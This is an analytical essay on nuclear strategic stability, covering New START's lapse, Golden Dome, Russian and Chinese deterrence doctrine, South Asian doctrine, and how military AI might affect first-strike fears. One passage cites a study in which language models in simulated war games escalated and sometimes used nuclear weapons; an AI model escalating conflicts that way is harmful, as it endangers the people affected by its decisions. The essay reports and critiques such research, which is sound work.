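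The American case for letting the New START limits lapse is mostly about China. Japan Today reports that some US politicians argued an extension would have made it harder to respond to the Chinese build-up. A treaty between two states does look less attractive when a third is expanding its arsenal quickly. Russia also weakened its complaint by suspending its participation in the treaty in 2023. The January 2025 executive order that launched Golden Dome names a secure American second-strike capability among its aims. That is an argument about stability in the narrow sense, but it concerns only the American half of mutual vulnerability. Defenders of Golden Dome can also point out that Russia has long kept missile interceptors around Moscow.

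Golden Dome's threat to Russian retaliation depends on how well it works. Before the project existed, Trenin thought American missile defence was unlikely to erode Russia's deterrent in the foreseeable future, though he said its long-term potential worried Russian planners. He also thought it practically impossible to destroy a nuclear arsenal with conventional precision weapons. Golden Dome is more ambitious than the missile defence he was judging. Even so, what Russia builds in case Golden Dome works is a greater danger at present than the shield itself.

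Some talks continue. Chinese and Russian officials met in Beijing in the week New START expired and agreed to defend arms control treaties, according to Sputnik's *China, Russia Reached Consensus on Multilateral Arms Control* (2026). At Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* reports no timetable or framework for arms control.

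### Strategic deterrence and the nuclear threshold

The Russian term for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, means roughly "holding back". *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025) explains that the Russian concept is much broader than the English one. Russia's Military Encyclopaedia defines strategic deterrence as a coordinated system of forceful and non-forceful measures that keep an opponent from doing damage on a strategic scale. Russia can combine nuclear threats with conventional strikes, diplomacy and information campaigns, in peacetime as well as in war. Western deterrence relies on the threat to act, whereas *sderzhivanie* can include acting before the opponent does what Russia wants to prevent.

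Zatsepina overstates how much of this concept is in Russia's 2024 nuclear policy. She lists precision weapons and "information confrontation" among the policy's core components of deterrence, but in the official English text, precision weapons appear as a threat from Russia's adversaries, and the phrase "information confrontation" does not appear. Russia does describe its policy in that text as a set of political, military, economic, information and other measures that rely on nuclear forces. The fuller concept comes from military doctrine and Russian strategic writing.

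Western readers disagree about whether this approach lowers the nuclear threshold, meaning how bad things must get before Russia uses nuclear weapons. In its 2020 policy, Russia reserved the right to use them against a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state". Since 2024, a conventional attack need only pose a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus (Arms Control Association, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*). Putin announced the change in advance, after a yearlong analysis by officials from several ministries, according to *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024). The revised policy also permits nuclear use if Russia has "reliable data" that a mass of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones has taken off and is crossing its border.

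NATO governments believe that Russia has a strategy of "escalate to de-escalate", in which it would use a few nuclear weapons to end a losing war on acceptable terms. They can point to Russia's 2024 policy, which lists stopping hostilities on acceptable terms as one purpose of nuclear deterrence. Trenin reports that Russian experts reject this reading, arguing that Moscow has traditionally thought a limited nuclear war impossible and that such a war would be fought on or near Russian soil. But Trenin himself calls possible first use to end a regional conflict a core element of deterrence strategy. The American analysts Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, whom Zatsepina cites, take a middle position. They think Russia plans for limited nuclear use to manage escalation, but does not count on the United States lacking small nuclear weapons to respond with.

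The text cannot settle the dispute, because Russia lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles. Ukrainian troops were holding part of Russia's Kursk region when Putin approved the new policy, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck Russian strategic bombers at their bases. Russia did not respond to either with nuclear weapons. Its threshold for nuclear use therefore seems higher than the broadest reading of the policy would suggest, but these cases do not show what it would do if it were losing a war to NATO.

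### Trenin's redefinition

Trenin argued in 2019 that the 1990 definition was still valid but no longer sufficient. Cold War planners measured unacceptable damage in millions of deaths. He thinks a nuclear strike on any large city would be unacceptable today, so a much smaller surviving force can deter. Equal numbers of weapons therefore matter little as long as each side can retaliate. He considers an all-out first strike among the United States, Russia and China pointless, so he sees a greater danger in regional wars in which a government might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

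He therefore redefined strategic stability as the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons, which in practice also means preventing major wars between nuclear powers. He added two technical conditions: nuclear forces and their command systems must be safe from paralysing cyberattacks, and states must ban antisatellite weapons.

Trenin's definition suits a world of nine nuclear powers better than the 1990 definition does, because it covers India, Pakistan and North Korea without requiring parity. But it comes close to defining stability as peace. A government can use the narrow concept to judge whether a particular missile in a particular place is dangerous. Trenin's definition mostly amounts to advice to avoid wars, and is less useful for choosing between weapons.

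He does make one concrete proposal, which is that Russia should plan mainly to retaliate after an attack. Putin had described launch on warning as Russia's main strategy, and Trenin worried that warning systems could mistakenly report an attack. Russia's submarines and mobile missiles are hard to destroy, and its command posts could send the order after the first explosions. (Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership.)

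Trenin was too hopeful about a world without treaties. He noted that the 2007 collapse of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe had not led to military escalation there. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes that example hard to rely on.

### What an American lead in AI would mean

Russia does not mention AI in its 2024 nuclear policy. Its 2025 joint statement with China has one sentence on military AI, about the two countries cooperating with each other and in international talks. One of their May 2026 statements lists AI among areas of commercial cooperation that include cars, ships and civil aircraft (HK01, *中俄聯合聲明*, 2026). The idea that an American lead in AI threatens stability is therefore inferred from Russia's broad concept of stability, though it is close to the 2016 complaint about states seeking a decisive advantage in military technology.

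If the United States used AI to track Russia's mobile missiles, both concepts would count this as destabilising, because Russia could do less damage in retaliation. If AI instead improved only American drones, logistics and battle planning, enough that Russia would quickly lose a conventional war, Russia's nuclear forces would remain as safe as before. An American using the narrow sense might therefore see no problem, but a Russian planner would see a change in the strategic balance. Under the 2024 policy, a conventional defeat that threatened Russia's territory could lead to nuclear use.

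Ellsberg's formula supports the Russian planner up to a point, because its general version lets the value of peace vary. The threshold was 0.9 when striking first meant a loss of 90, being struck first meant a loss of 100 and peace meant no loss. But a government that is losing a conventional war also loses by waiting. If it values the coming defeat as a loss of 50, the threshold is (90 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.8. If defeat would also bring down the regime, and the loss is 80, the threshold falls to 10 / 20, or 0.5. The threshold falls in both cases without any change in anyone's nuclear weapons. The figures are invented and the formula deals only with all-out strikes, but a desperate government would be more tempted to use a few weapons for the same reason.

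This mechanism works only if Russia is losing a war or expects to. It also predates AI. Trenin explains that Russia dropped its no-first-use pledge after the Soviet collapse because its conventional forces had become so weak. AI could worsen that imbalance, but so could a rival's better aircraft or larger defence budget.

A bigger weakness of the wide concept is that it gives no way to tell a harmless American advance from a dangerous one. If the lead itself is the threat, only American restraint across all military AI would remove it, and no American government is likely to agree to that while Russia pursues the same technology. Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and in February 2024 he approved a new national AI strategy through 2030. Analysts Zatsepina cites say Russia already fears falling behind both the United States and China. A narrower agreement, for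 instance on systems that track mobile missiles, would at least deal with something both governments consider dangerous.

### Does doctrine change what AI does?

Zatsepina starts from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that nuclear weapons make governments cautious and that their spread could make war less likely. She asks whether more AI would also bring more stability, and concludes that under present conditions it would not.

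Her reasoning begins with the different meanings that countries give to deterrence. People who build an AI system for nuclear decisions have to decide what counts as a threat and what a rival's move probably means, and they will draw on their own country's doctrine. Two rivals' systems may therefore classify the same event differently. The systems' speed leaves officials less time to notice the difference, and their opacity makes it harder to find. Each side may then take a step that it considers defensive but the other sees as preparation for war. Such inadvertent escalation can happen even when every system is working as designed.

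Suppose Russia moves mobile missiles out of their garrisons during a crisis. Russian officers might see this as holding NATO back. A Western program that had learned to associate such movements with preparations for attack would report a higher q. NATO might then put bombers on alert, and a Russian system might treat that as confirmation that an attack was coming.

The premise that doctrines differ is well supported, but the argument is weaker on what AI adds, since human analysts already misread foreign doctrine, as Zatsepina acknowledges. Much military AI also involves little doctrine. A classifier that finds missile launchers in photographs will find the same launchers for either side. Doctrine matters when someone decides what the launchers' movement means, and a careful government could ask a language model to interpret that movement from Russian assumptions as well as its own. Zatsepina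 considers similar proposals for using AI to understand adversaries better, but thinks they depend on transparency and trust that rivals seldom have. That is a fair objection to shared systems, but a less convincing one to a tool that one government uses privately to check its own analysts.

Her evidence does not test the central claim. The article is a study of texts, and she says it makes no empirical claims about AI in Russian nuclear forces. She cites a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models in simulated war games tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons, but she calls such experiments limited and stylised. They suggest that models can be aggressive, but they do not show that clashing doctrines make models misread each other. Researchers could test this by giving the same ambiguous crisis to systems built on Russian and on American assumptions,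 then comparing the systems' estimates of how likely an attack is with those of human analysts from each country.

An analyst who knows only what a program does cannot tell how it will affect stability. For example, software that identifies large groups of drones on radar might produce a false report. In a country that plans to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, that report might keep air defence crews on alert for a night unnecessarily. In Russia, it could become part of the "reliable data" on which the 2024 policy allows the president to use nuclear weapons.

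## How China understands stability

China has signed joint statements on strategic stability with Russia, but it built its nuclear forces on a different idea. Moscow wanted as many strategic weapons as Washington, while Beijing thought for decades that a small force was enough, as long as no enemy could be sure of destroying all of it.

The Chinese government's statements on stability are short and consistent, with almost no numbers. Chinese scholars and military researchers go into far more detail about threats and technology, but they do not speak for the government. In ChinaTalk's interview *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the political scientist Fiona Cunningham explains that outsiders can still learn from Chinese military texts because an army has to teach its own officers, and a threat deters only if the enemy knows something about it. She adds that open sources will never reveal China's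 war plans or what its leaders were thinking when they made a choice.

### What the government declares

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the government's first white paper on arms control since 2005. It repeats a pledge China has made since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and not to use them or threaten to use them against states that have none.

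China calls its arsenal "lean and effective" and says it keeps its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security". It gives no number for this minimum, but it lists what it is improving: early warning, command and control, rapid response, survivability, and its missiles' ability to get through defences. A minimum of this kind rises whenever an enemy gets better at finding missiles or shooting them down, so a government can enlarge its arsenal greatly and still call it minimal. Britain reasoned in a similar way when it raised its warhead ceiling in 2021.

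The government also says that China has never engaged, and never will engage, in a nuclear arms race over spending, numbers or scale. In June 2026, shortly after SIPRI reported that the Chinese stockpile had grown again, a defence ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, told critics to stop "unfounded speculations and propaganda", according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). If an arms race means trying to match a rival, the official claim is defensible, because China is far behind. But if China is building because it is worried about American weapons, the build-up is a sign that arms race stability has weakened.

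China argues that openness about intentions and policies matters more than openness about numbers. Rust (2025) writes in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* that the white paper may disappoint readers who hoped for details of the arsenal, but that China was never likely to provide them.

China also wants to exchange no-first-use pledges with the United States, Russia, Britain and France. It sent them a draft treaty in 1994 and raised the idea again in July 2024. In Ellsberg's terms, if everyone believed the pledges, q, the perceived chance of an enemy attack, would fall close to zero. A government that expects no attack has no reason to strike first out of fear, however exposed the other side's weapons are. But nobody can verify a promise about a future crisis, and Washington wants to keep the option of first use for the sake of its allies.

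### First-strike uncertainty

Chinese scholars have done more than the government to explain why a small force might be enough. In a 2013 article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, the political scientist Wu Riqiang argued that China relied on first-strike uncertainty, meaning that an attacker could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon. To be certain of that, it would have to know how many weapons there were, where they were, and whether its own missiles would work as planned. Chinese leaders thought that the remaining chance of losing cities would deter it. Li Bin, a physicist who taught arms control at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has argued that secrecy about numbers protects a small force, since an attacker that has found 20 missiles, for example, cannot tell whether there are more.

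American planners usually set a stricter test, assured retaliation, which requires the defender to be confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. First-strike uncertainty depends on the attacker's doubts, and a force can create a good deal of doubt in an attacker while giving its owner little confidence.

Ellsberg's formula shows how much first-strike uncertainty depends on psychology. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American president believed a first strike had an 80 per cent chance of destroying every Chinese missile that could reach the United States, and a 20 per cent chance of leaving a few that would cause a loss of 50. The expected loss from retaliation, Lr, would be 10. If being struck first meant a loss of 100, the first-strike threshold would be 0.1, which looks dangerously low. Someone who trusts first-strike uncertainty would reply that no president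 would treat a one-in-five chance of losing several cities as a small loss. They could add that a country with a no-first-use pledge gives others little reason to put q, the probability that it will strike first, anywhere near 0.1. The first reply depends on the president being cautious, and the second on the president believing the pledge.

The historical record supports the idea that Chinese leaders were content with a small nuclear force. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher who uses Chinese-language sources that Western scholars have often neglected, traces the force back to the 1950s. In 1957 Premier Zhou Enlai said that it "should not be large". The next year Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs would be enough to wipe out a country such as West Germany. According to Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), the leadership considered the force sufficient in the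 1980s, once it could strike back at Soviet cities. China then stopped building weapons and producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that warheads need.

That force could do almost no damage to the United States, so American leaders had little reason to fear Chinese retaliation. For some years, China's security from American attack therefore rested mainly on good relations with Washington, which China then treated as a quasi-ally.

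### Unequal arsenals and the refusal of limits

Asymmetric stability is a relationship in which neither side has reason to strike first, even though one has many more weapons. It requires the weaker state to be able to retaliate and the stronger one not to try to escape that retaliation. On this view, China, with 620 warheads, does not need to match the 3,700 in the American stockpile.

China, as the weaker side, depends on American restraint. The United States could build more accurate missiles or better missile defences to limit the damage China can inflict, but China has no comparable way to reduce its own exposure to thousands of American warheads. This helps explain why Beijing wants Washington to acknowledge mutual vulnerability, which American governments have been reluctant to do in public. The Chinese government makes the point indirectly in the white paper, accusing "a certain country"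 of seeking absolute security through Golden Dome and calling for an end to global missile defence systems.

The same reasoning makes China reluctant to accept numerical limits. Zee News' *How many nuclear weapons China has compared to US and Russia* reports that Chinese officials have called proposals for three-way talks with the United States and Russia "unfair, unnecessary and impractical". In the white paper, the government says the countries with the largest arsenals must first make drastic, verifiable cuts, and that others should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". It does not say how small the American and Russian arsenals would have to be.

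The Chinese objection has some merit. A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, the New START figure, would not constrain China, while a freeze at present levels would make its inferiority permanent. Verification is also riskier for a small force, because inspectors who count launchers tell a potential attacker how many it has to find.

But China has weakened this argument by expanding its arsenal. Anyone with satellite photographs can count its new silos, so secrecy about numbers protects it less than before. Its silence about how large the arsenal will become also encourages American planners to assume the worst and ask for the forces that China fears. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, attributes the secrecy to Beijing's limited appreciation of the value of reassuring adversaries, according to Adevărul's *Planurile nucleare ale Chinei pentru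 2026*.

### Two readings of the build-up

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Since 2020 it has built about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. SIPRI estimates that the stockpile grew by 90 warheads in one year and 100 in the next, but by only about 20 in the year to January 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the stockpile at about 600 and reports that more warheads are in production for future delivery systems.

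Many in Washington call this a "strategic breakout" from China's old policy. The phrase covers suspicions that China wants parity with the United States, wants to coerce its neighbours with nuclear threats, or is preparing for limited nuclear war. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others, because a state can coerce a neighbour without parity and can seek parity for status, as Russia partly does.

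Zhang thinks instead that China is applying an old strategy to a new adversary. Chinese leaders have always shaped the force around the country they considered their main threat. The plan they approved in 1965, when both superpowers were hostile, assigned targets to each type of missile. The DF-4, for example, was meant for Moscow and the American bomber base on Guam, and the DF-5 for the continental United States. After the border clashes of 1969, they turned the programme against the Soviet Union. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. They worried most about whether their weapons would survive an American counterforce strike and get through missile defences.

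Zhang's account does not easily explain the silos. A government worried about survival would normally prefer missiles on trucks or submarines, as Ellsberg did, because satellites can find silos, which cannot move. China may want to make an attacker use up warheads on the silos, or it may intend to launch on warning, before the silos are hit. The US Defense Department believes that China is building that capability, and the "rapid response" in the white paper could refer to it. Launch on warning is compatible with no first use if the enemy has already fired, but if China launched on a false warning, it would break its pledge and start a nuclear war.

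Zhao argues that China's land, sea and air forces together already give it a solid second-strike capability. He says that if China's aim was to move from a force that merely exists to one that is credible in operation, it may have succeeded. Anyone who explains the buildup by survivability must then explain why it continues. Golden Dome offers a partial explanation, but President Trump launched it in 2025, about a decade after the date Zhang gives for China's decision on the size of the buildup. On the survivability reading, the original plan would have to be a response to earlier American defences and precision weapons.

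The breakout interpretation also has problems. Mahmud (2026), in *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion*, reports SIPRI's assessment that China might have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by the end of the decade, but would still have far fewer warheads. Zhang considers parity impossible and thinks the force is limited by its readiness and its submarines. He does not think fissile material will constrain China as much as many people assume, so it is hard to predict how large the arsenal could become. China also keeps the great majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, which does not fit well with preparing for nuclear coercion, because threats work better when the weapons look ready.

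Some of China's new weapons could serve either retaliation or a surprise attack. In September 2025 China paraded the DF-5C, a missile that state media said had a range of more than 20,000 kilometres. Observers quoted by Adevărul think it might lead to a system that sends a warhead part of the way round the Earth in orbit, so that it arrives from a direction early-warning radars don't cover. Such a weapon could help a retaliatory strike get past missile defences, but it could also help a surprise attack.

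According to a 2024 Carnegie Endowment report, China for decades kept a modest nuclear strategy that prioritized stability in the narrow sense with the Soviet Union and the United States. Its nuclear expansion, its growing interest in launching under attack and its stated ambition to build a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" raise urgent questions about that approach.

Fear of an American first strike explains well why the build-up began, but less well where it is heading, which Chinese leaders may not have settled themselves. Zhang expects its final size to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington builds. If he is right, Chinese construction should slow when American programmes do. If it does not, the breakout interpretation will be more plausible.

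### The DF-26

The Chinese government has said very little about the DF-26, although it is one of the most worrying missiles in the region. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control* notes that China's 2019 defence white paper announced only that the "intermediate and long-range ballistic missile" had entered service. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 100 DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role and about 200 do not.

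In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have strong reasons to attack DF-26 missiles, since the conventional version can reach Guam. If American forces destroyed 30 launchers without knowing which warheads they carried, on average about 10 would be nuclear, and Chinese commanders might fear that the United States would attack their intercontinental missiles next.

China's no-first-use pledge does not allow a nuclear reply to a conventional attack, even one that destroys Chinese nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could keep the pledge and still alarm Washington, for example by fitting stored warheads to missiles and sending the remaining launchers into the countryside.

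China could reduce the danger of mixing nuclear and conventional DF-26s by basing the nuclear ones separately and saying where they are. But an attacker would then know which launchers to destroy first to disarm China, and which it could hit without touching the nuclear force. The mixture may therefore suit Beijing, because it makes an enemy hesitate before attacking any DF-26. In peacetime, this ambiguity adds to an attacker's uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed, but it could cause a serious misunderstanding once a conventional war has begun.

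AI could make this worse. A program that finds mobile launchers in satellite photographs might let American forces hit many more DF-26s, but a photograph of a launcher usually does not show what kind of warhead it carries. If American forces could find more launchers but still not tell which ones were nuclear, they would hit more nuclear launchers by accident.

### Official and scholarly views of AI

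In the 2025 white paper, the government groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as fields where fast military development is "reshaping the traditional strategic offense-defense dynamic" and creating new challenges to stability. The government also wants AI for its own armed forces. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) quotes Xi's 2022 call for a powerful system of strategic deterrence and faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call the wider goal "intelligentisation", which means organising warfare around AI and automation.

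China has said almost nothing official about which nuclear tasks it would give to AI, beyond agreeing with the United States in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. More specific views are available only from scholars and military researchers.

In a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng saw stabilising uses for AI but also a threat to the ability to retaliate. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai took a similar view in a 2019 essay. She thinks Cold War stability, which rested on nuclear weapons, has become a "complex strategic stability" that also covers conventional forces, economic interdependence and technology. Her concept is an academic version of the broad one in the 2016 statement by Russia and China, which she cites.

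Cai's detailed analysis in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* is more useful for judging particular systems. She writes that better early warning might make an accidental launch less likely, and better missile tracking might build trust by making both sides easier to observe. In a crisis, the same tracking could raise tension, and a flawed or hacked system could help start a war. She expects AI that recognises targets and combines sensor data to affect China and Russia most, because they rely mainly on mobile missiles, though she says such systems remain extremely difficult to build.

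She also argues that a state with advanced AI could clearly assess how likely and how destructive an enemy's counterattack would be, and would therefore have more options. If China deters partly through first-strike uncertainty, AI could weaken deterrence just by giving the attacker a better estimate, before anyone destroys a missile. A confident estimate might have the same effect even if it were wrong.

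Chinese experts disagree about how much drone swarms could threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published a survey of their writing by Alex Lewis Richter, a student at Berkeley. One article in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, warned that swarms could get through air defences and destroy so much of a country's ability to retaliate that the attacker would have "unilaterally assured destruction". Sceptics replied that drones with conventional explosives are ineffective against hardened silos and would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean. Some writers think underwater drones could follow submarines through narrow straits, which worries them because China has only six missile submarines. Others doubt that anyone could deploy enough drones to cover the sea.

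Richter also found that some Chinese experts want AI in China's own warning systems. They think it could sort incoming data, separate false alarms from real ones and give leaders more time, or suggest responses. Other Chinese experts object that there have been few nuclear crises to train it on. They also fear data poisoning, in which an enemy shows or hides information so that a model draws the wrong conclusion, and fake recordings of leaders planted for a foreign intelligence service to find.

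The PLA pays close attention to AI for uses far beyond nuclear weapons. Yuan cites a March 2026 RAND Corporation study for the point that integrating AI into operations is essential to intelligentisation and could help China overtake the United States militarily. He also describes Chinese concerns that American AI, combined with precision weapons, could threaten missiles on land and at sea while improving missile defence. Chinese writers also worry that neither side could predict what the other's AI would recommend, because its reasoning is hard to inspect.

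Chinese experts also doubt their own military's ability to use AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that they worry about weak testing standards, how the PLA collects and manages data, and whether it can build systems that officers can trust.

### The New York Times review and the 90 seconds

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese civilian and military studies, along with interviews with experts and former American officials. Its central finding was that Chinese researchers fear American AI could help locate and destroy China's nuclear missiles. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China worries the United States could strike quickly as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place, according to udn's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*.

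Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less by integrating AI and other technologies into its decision systems (quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). The 90-second figure drew the most attention, but it comes from a hypothetical scenario and does not measure how fast any existing system works. It is also unrelated to American estimates that China's satellites can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds.

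The scenario also leaves out much of what a successful first strike would need. The attacker's sensors would first have to find a mobile launcher. A faster decision does not shorten a missile's flight, and the launcher can keep moving while the missile is in the air, so the attacker would also have to track the launcher throughout and be able to redirect the missile. Clubic, a French technology site, says the change would be in the information that reaches decision-makers before a launch order, and that humans would still make the decision.

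Two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false data and disrupt decisions all along the chain of command, and udn reports that Chinese military researchers fear a catastrophic misjudgement. In Ellsberg's terms, false data could push q above the threshold even though nothing in the world had changed. A 90-second process would leave almost no time to discover the mistake.

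The review is good evidence of what Chinese researchers worry about, but much weaker evidence of what American AI can do. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Researchers in any country may emphasise threats that make their own work look important. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, told the newspaper that the risks weigh heavily in China's strategic calculations. He is well placed to judge, but his remark is not a government position.

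Such fears could affect policy even while they remain unproven. According to the review, they might make China less willing to limit its arsenal, which is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Secrecy on both sides makes it hard for Washington to judge how seriously China's leaders take the danger and for Beijing to judge whether it is real.

The Chinese literature as a whole also applies a double standard. Many writers assume that American AI will work well enough to disarm China, while others doubt that Chinese AI can be trusted with warning data. Scarce training data, deception and poor testing would affect American systems too. An American president who understood this would have less confidence in a first strike than the Chinese scenarios suppose, but Chinese planners cannot count on a president understanding it.

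## Stability between India and Pakistan, with China alongside

China builds its nuclear forces with the United States in mind, India has to plan for China's, and Pakistan plans for India's. Sood (2026), a retired Indian diplomat, describes this in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* as a chain of loosely linked pairs. Sood thinks most writing on deterrence fits such unequal relationships poorly because it draws on the American-Soviet rivalry. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, reached a similar conclusion from the Pakistani side after studying five crises.

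### Why the American-Soviet concept fits badly

India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, where their troops face each other across a ceasefire line called the Line of Control. The two countries fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, and since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 they have had a limited war and several armed crises. Missiles would need only minutes to cross the border. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, had no territorial dispute with each other, and their main cities were thousands of kilometres apart.

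Most of these crises began with a terrorist attack in India by a group based in Pakistan. India holds the Pakistani state responsible, and Pakistan usually denies responsibility. A group that neither government fully controls can therefore start a crisis, whereas Cold War theorists worried about a government deciding to strike first.

India also has a larger army and economy than Pakistan, which relies on nuclear weapons to offset them. Washington and Moscow could limit missiles in one negotiation and leave tanks for another, but Pakistan can't separate nuclear and conventional arms so easily. India wants nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack, so it sees no reason to discuss its tanks in return for Pakistani nuclear restraint.

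Outsiders also matter more here than in Schelling's and Ellsberg's models, which have two players and nobody who might step in to stop the fight. Sood argues that Pakistani leaders talk up the nuclear danger partly to bring in the United States, which then presses India to hold back.

Sethi (2020), in *Complexities of Achieving Strategic Stability in Southern Asia*, points out that India, Pakistan and China can each retaliate after an attack and that none can shield itself from the others. By that narrow standard the region is reasonably stable, although India and Pakistan keep fighting.

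### India: minimum deterrence and massive retaliation

India's official nuclear doctrine is a one-page press release that the Prime Minister's Office (2003) issued on 4 January 2003. An advisory board wrote a longer text in 1999, but it is still a draft, according to CAPS (2023), a New Delhi research institute. The press release commits India to a "credible minimum deterrent" and to using nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack "on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere", though India keeps the option of a nuclear reply to a major biological or chemical attack. Its retaliation to a first strike "will be massive", and only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise it.

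Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear specialist at a New Delhi institute, argues that India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is stabilising. She reasons that a country that will not fire first has no need to fire early, so it concentrates on weapons that can survive an attack. An enemy that believes the pledge need not fear losing its own weapons, so it has no need to rush either. Shivshankar Menon, a former Indian national security adviser, adds that the pledge helps India avoid wasting time and effort on a nuclear arms race, according to the Stimson Center. Rajesh Basrur, an Indian political scientist, argued in *Minimum Deterrence and India's Nuclear Security* (2006) that even a modest risk of nuclear retaliation deters, so India needs neither a large force nor one on high alert. His position resembles the Chinese idea of first-strike uncertainty.

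The promise of massive retaliation is harder to defend. If Pakistan fired one small nuclear weapon at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, India's doctrine would call for a devastating reply, and Pakistan would then destroy Indian cities. Pakistani planners may doubt that any Indian prime minister would accept that exchange over a tank column. Sood answers that India treats battlefield and strategic nuclear weapons alike, because distances are short and populations dense. He may be right about the physical effects, but the threat can deter Pakistan only if its planners believe it.

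Pakistan also doubts India's no-first-use pledge. According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, Indian official statements have significantly diluted it. In 2019, for example, the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India's future policy would depend on circumstances. The same year, the American scholars Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued that India was acquiring more accurate missiles and better surveillance than it needed for retaliation against cities, which suggested an interest in counterforce. Sethi answers such doubts by arguing that India's small force and relaxed alert levels show that the pledge is serious. That argument is weaker than it was in 2020, because India now appears to send a submarine to sea with nuclear missiles aboard.

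### Pakistan: full-spectrum deterrence

Pakistan has never published a nuclear doctrine. Its officials think that an enemy who knew the exact threshold for nuclear use would operate just below it. In *Pakistan's Nuclear Use Doctrine* (2016), Sadia Tasleem of Quaid-i-Azam University in Islamabad pieced the doctrine together from statements, interviews and missile tests. She found that Pakistan had always kept the option of first use and directed its policy at India, but that much of the rest had changed.

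In 2002 Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear programme, told two Italian physicists that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence as a state were at stake. The dangers he named were losing a large part of its territory, losing a large part of its army or air force, economic strangulation, and Indian efforts to destabilise the country from within. After terrorists attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India had mobilised for war, but its reserve formations took more than a month to reach the border. Indian strategists began to discuss "Cold Start", a plan for quick, shallow attacks by smaller units that would be too limited to trigger Pakistani nuclear use. Indian officials said that they had not adopted it. Pakistan nevertheless changed its policy and built the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 70 kilometres, so that it could threaten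 to answer such an attack with a small nuclear weapon.

Pakistan calls its nuclear policy full-spectrum deterrence, which means having nuclear options at every level, from a battlefield to a distant city. *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026) presents the policy as a defensive response to India's conventional modernisation, missile defences and readiness to use force. In Akhtar's account, Pakistan cares less about having more warheads than about keeping them safe and able to get through India's defences. SIPRI's estimates are consistent with this, since Pakistan's total has stayed at 170 warheads for several years while India's has risen from 172 to 190.

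Tasleem is more sceptical of the policy, although she shares much of the Pakistani view of the threat. Pakistan's government describes minimum deterrence as "dynamic", which makes its minimum as elastic as China's. A battlefield missile such as the Nasr needs to be near the front with its warhead, and an officer there may need authority to fire it. Pakistan stores warheads apart from launchers and keeps the decision at the top. Keeping these safeguards may make the Nasr too slow to stop tanks, but giving them up raises the risk of unauthorised or panicky use. NATO's nuclear plans for Europe raised similar problems in the 1960s, and Dalton and Tasleem (2019) argue in *Nuclear Emulation* that Pakistan copied the alliance's strategy along with its contradictions.

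Tasleem also found almost no discussion in Pakistan of how to stop a war once it had begun. Many strategists assumed that deterrence would not fail, and that the outcome would be unpredictable if it did. She considered this belief itself destabilising, because it discouraged people from preparing for failure.

### The stability-instability paradox

Sethi and Tasleem both describe countries whose nuclear weapons seem to prevent a large war, but not smaller ones. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder explained in 1965 how this could happen. If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can use limited force because the other is unlikely to answer with nuclear weapons. Stability at the nuclear level then makes smaller conflicts more likely, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

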